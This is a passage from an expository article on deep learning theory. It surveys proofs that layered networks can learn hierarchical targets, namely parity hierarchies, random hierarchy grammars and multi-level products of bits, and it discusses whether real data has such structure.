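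The product of eight ±1 bits can be built up in levels. If the labels include x_1x_2, x_3x_4, x_5x_6 and x_7x_8, the two products of four bits, and the product of all eight, then each label above the lowest level is the product of two others. A learner that saw only the product of all eight, and did not know which of many bits were in it, would face the parity problem, which no efficient SQ algorithm can solve.

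The learner is a residual network, in which each block adds a correction to its input h:

h + W_2 σ(W_1h + b).

The weights W_1 and b are random and stay fixed. Training sets W_2 one block at a time, and each block's training problem is convex. The first block gets the signs of the lowest-level labels right, because combinations of enough random units can approximate any low-degree polynomial. But it may output 0.2 where the label is 1, and the next level depends on the labels themselves. Later blocks fix this by approximating the polynomial 1.5t − 0.5t³, which pushes values towards ±1. Applied repeatedly, it takes 0.2 to 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80 and 0.94. Once the outputs are close enough to ±1, the next block can learn the next level.

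If the polynomials have constant degree, the network size, number of examples and running time are all polynomial, but the bounds are still enormous. With a million examples and labels that are each the product of two others, Daniely's formulas give about 1,400 blocks per level, and the main term in their width exceeds 10^15. He expects these bounds to be far from the best possible.

Any polynomial-size circuit fits this framework if each of its gates has a label, so the targets can include any efficiently computable function. Earlier guarantees for gradient-based training covered only functions computable by logarithmic-depth circuits. The hardness results do not apply, because labelling every gate of a decryption circuit reveals the intermediate values, and decryption is hard to learn when those values are hidden.

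### Learning a grammar from the final label

Also in January 2026, *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues) removed the need for intermediate labels for a class of targets defined by a grammar. Each example starts as a label. A rule replaces the label with a string of s symbols, further rules replace each of these with s new symbols, and so on for L levels. Each symbol has m possible rules, and the process picks one at random. The learner must recover the label from the final string, which has length d = s^L. It is given s, but its training data contain only final strings and their labels.

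The key assumption is that a patch of s symbols at any level says something about the label on its own. Consider a small grammar with two levels:

- The label + becomes aa or ab, and − becomes ba or bb.
- The symbol a becomes xx or yy, and b becomes xy or yx.

Strings that begin with xx or yy have the label +, and those that begin with xy or yx have the label −. A learner that predicts the label from the first patch alone will therefore treat xx and yy alike, and so it learns to distinguish a from b without seeing either symbol. In larger grammars, a patch usually changes the label probabilities only slightly, but two patches from the same symbol always change them in the same way.

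The learner is a convolutional network with L layers, trained from the bottom up. Each layer applies fixed random features to its patches and fits a linear map from the first patch to the label, which is a convex problem. The same rules apply everywhere in the string, so the learner can reuse that map on all the other patches. The outputs, which approximate label probabilities, replace the hidden symbols in the next layer. Ren and colleagues proved that about m^L examples are enough, up to smaller factors, and that the width and number of training steps are polynomial in m^L and the other parameters. They also assume that no two symbols at a level can produce the same patch, and that no possible patch is too rare.

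For m = s = 3 and L = 4, the strings have 81 symbols and m^L is also 81. The researchers who introduced these grammars in 2024 estimated that a shallow network needs about m^d examples, which here is 3^81, or about 4 × 10^38. That estimate comes from heuristic arguments and experiments, so the result for deep networks on these grammars is proved, but the shallow networks' need for more examples is not.

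### Constant depth against logarithmic depth

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved both sides for another class. The inputs are uniformly random strings of d bits, each ±1, and the learner sees one real-valued label. For d = 8, a typical target is

f(x) = (1/√3) [½(x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8) + (1/√2)(x_1x_2x_3x_4 + x_5x_6x_7x_8) + x_1x_2⋯x_8].

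In general there are log₂ d levels, each contributing equally to the mean square, and the learner is not given the pairing of the products. These are the same products as in the parity example, but here the intermediate products are terms of a single label instead of separate labels.

A learner can find the pairs that appear in f by correlating the label with every product of two bits. It then multiplies the products it has found and tests the results, which reveals the terms of degree four, and so on. For d = 1,024, each layer tests about 2 million candidates, while there are 2^1024 possible products. Ren and colleagues implement this as a network with one more layer than there are levels, trained by adjusting one weight at a time and setting small weights to zero. The guarantee covers any function with polynomially many terms, none of them too small, in which every high-degree term is a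 product of a constant number of simpler terms or input bits. Training takes polynomial time, but for the functions above, the bound on the number of examples grows like d^10, up to logarithmic factors.

For the lower bound, they showed that a network of constant depth and polynomial width is close to a polynomial of degree far below √d if its activations are smooth and its weight matrices have small norms. At least a third of the mean square of f lies in terms of degree √d or more, and the low-degree polynomial contains none of these terms. Every such network therefore has a root mean square error of at least 1/4, however it is trained.

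The smoothness condition covers the sigmoid, tanh and GELU but not the ReLU, whose kink rules out the polynomial approximation used in the proof. The norm condition is also restrictive. With two hidden layers, the weight matrices may have norms up to d^c for some c below 1/4,096, so they can reach a norm of 2 only when d exceeds 2^4096. The theorem describes the limit as d goes to infinity and gives no information about networks of practical size. The deep learner also has unusual layers that compute products directly, but Ren and colleagues show how to convert the trained model into a standard network with two extra layers.

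### Are real targets like this?

One objection to these theorems is that researchers chose the targets because they are learnable, and real targets may look quite different. Arora and colleagues conceded that real networks are not random, but replied that the theories of error-correcting codes and compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, also began with random constructions. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because an engineer can choose to make a code random, whereas nobody chooses the function that a learner has to find in a set of photographs.

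Daniely goes further, arguing that the people who supply labels can also name parts of their own reasoning. Someone who recognizes a car can also point out wheels, windows and curves, and the internet contains an enormous number of such labels, from very simple to very complex. He formalizes this by modeling the brain as a layered circuit in which each neuron depends on a few others. Each label is a majority vote among k randomly chosen neurons of one layer, some of them negated. With somewhat more than k²d² labels per layer, for d neurons in each, the labels almost certainly form a hierarchy that his network can learn, without the teacher having to report any individual neuron.

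This makes it plausible that human labels have some hierarchical structure, but the theorem requires much more, including that every training example come with all its labels. A photograph tagged "car" rarely also has labels for its dark regions. Daniely acknowledges this limitation, as well as those of the layer-by-layer training and non-standard loss function. He says other algorithms can easily learn these hierarchies from one positive label per example, but whether gradient-based training of a network can do so is open. He also proposes testing whether real data with enough labels are hierarchical.

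The two later classes need no extra labels, but the final label must contain clues to the intermediate steps. Ren and colleagues expect this to hold unless the grammar's rules are adversarial, and they prove it for random rules in one range of parameters. But the exceptions can be very simple. If + becomes aa or bb and − becomes ab or ba in the small grammar above, every first patch is equally common under both labels, so the lowest layer has nothing to learn from.
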